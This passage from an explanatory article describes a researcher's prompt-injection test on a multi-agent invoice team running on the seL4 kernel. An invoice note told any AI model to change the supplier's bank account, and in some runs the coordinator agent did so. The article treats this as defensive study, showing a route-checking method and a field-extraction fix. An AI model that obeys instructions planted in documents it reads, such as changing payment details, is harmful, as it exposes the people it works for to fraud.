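The proofs don't cover Alhindi's prototype, for several of these reasons. It uses a test build of the kernel on a simulated processor, and nobody has yet verified the software that sets up the compartments. The program that holds the key to the language model runs on an ordinary computer outside seL4.

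A wrong policy can be hard to notice when each part of it looks reasonable. In Alhindi's invoice team, one agent reads suppliers' emails, another checks the invoices, a third approves payments and a fourth makes them. A coordinator manages the others and can change suppliers' account numbers. Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The kernel enforced its rules correctly in all 40 runs, but the agents passed the note to the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved the invoices with the old account numbers, but the next payment would have used the new one.

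The company can look for such a route before it starts the system, because seL4's configuration lists every permitted connection. Untrusted text and private data can each reach an agent directly or through other agents. The team is at risk if both can reach an agent that can also change something or send data out. Four of the five agents fail this test as part of the team, though none fails it alone.

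Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This repair suits invoices because the team needs only a few fixed details from each email. It wouldn't work for answering a supplier's complaint, because the agent would need to read what the supplier wrote.
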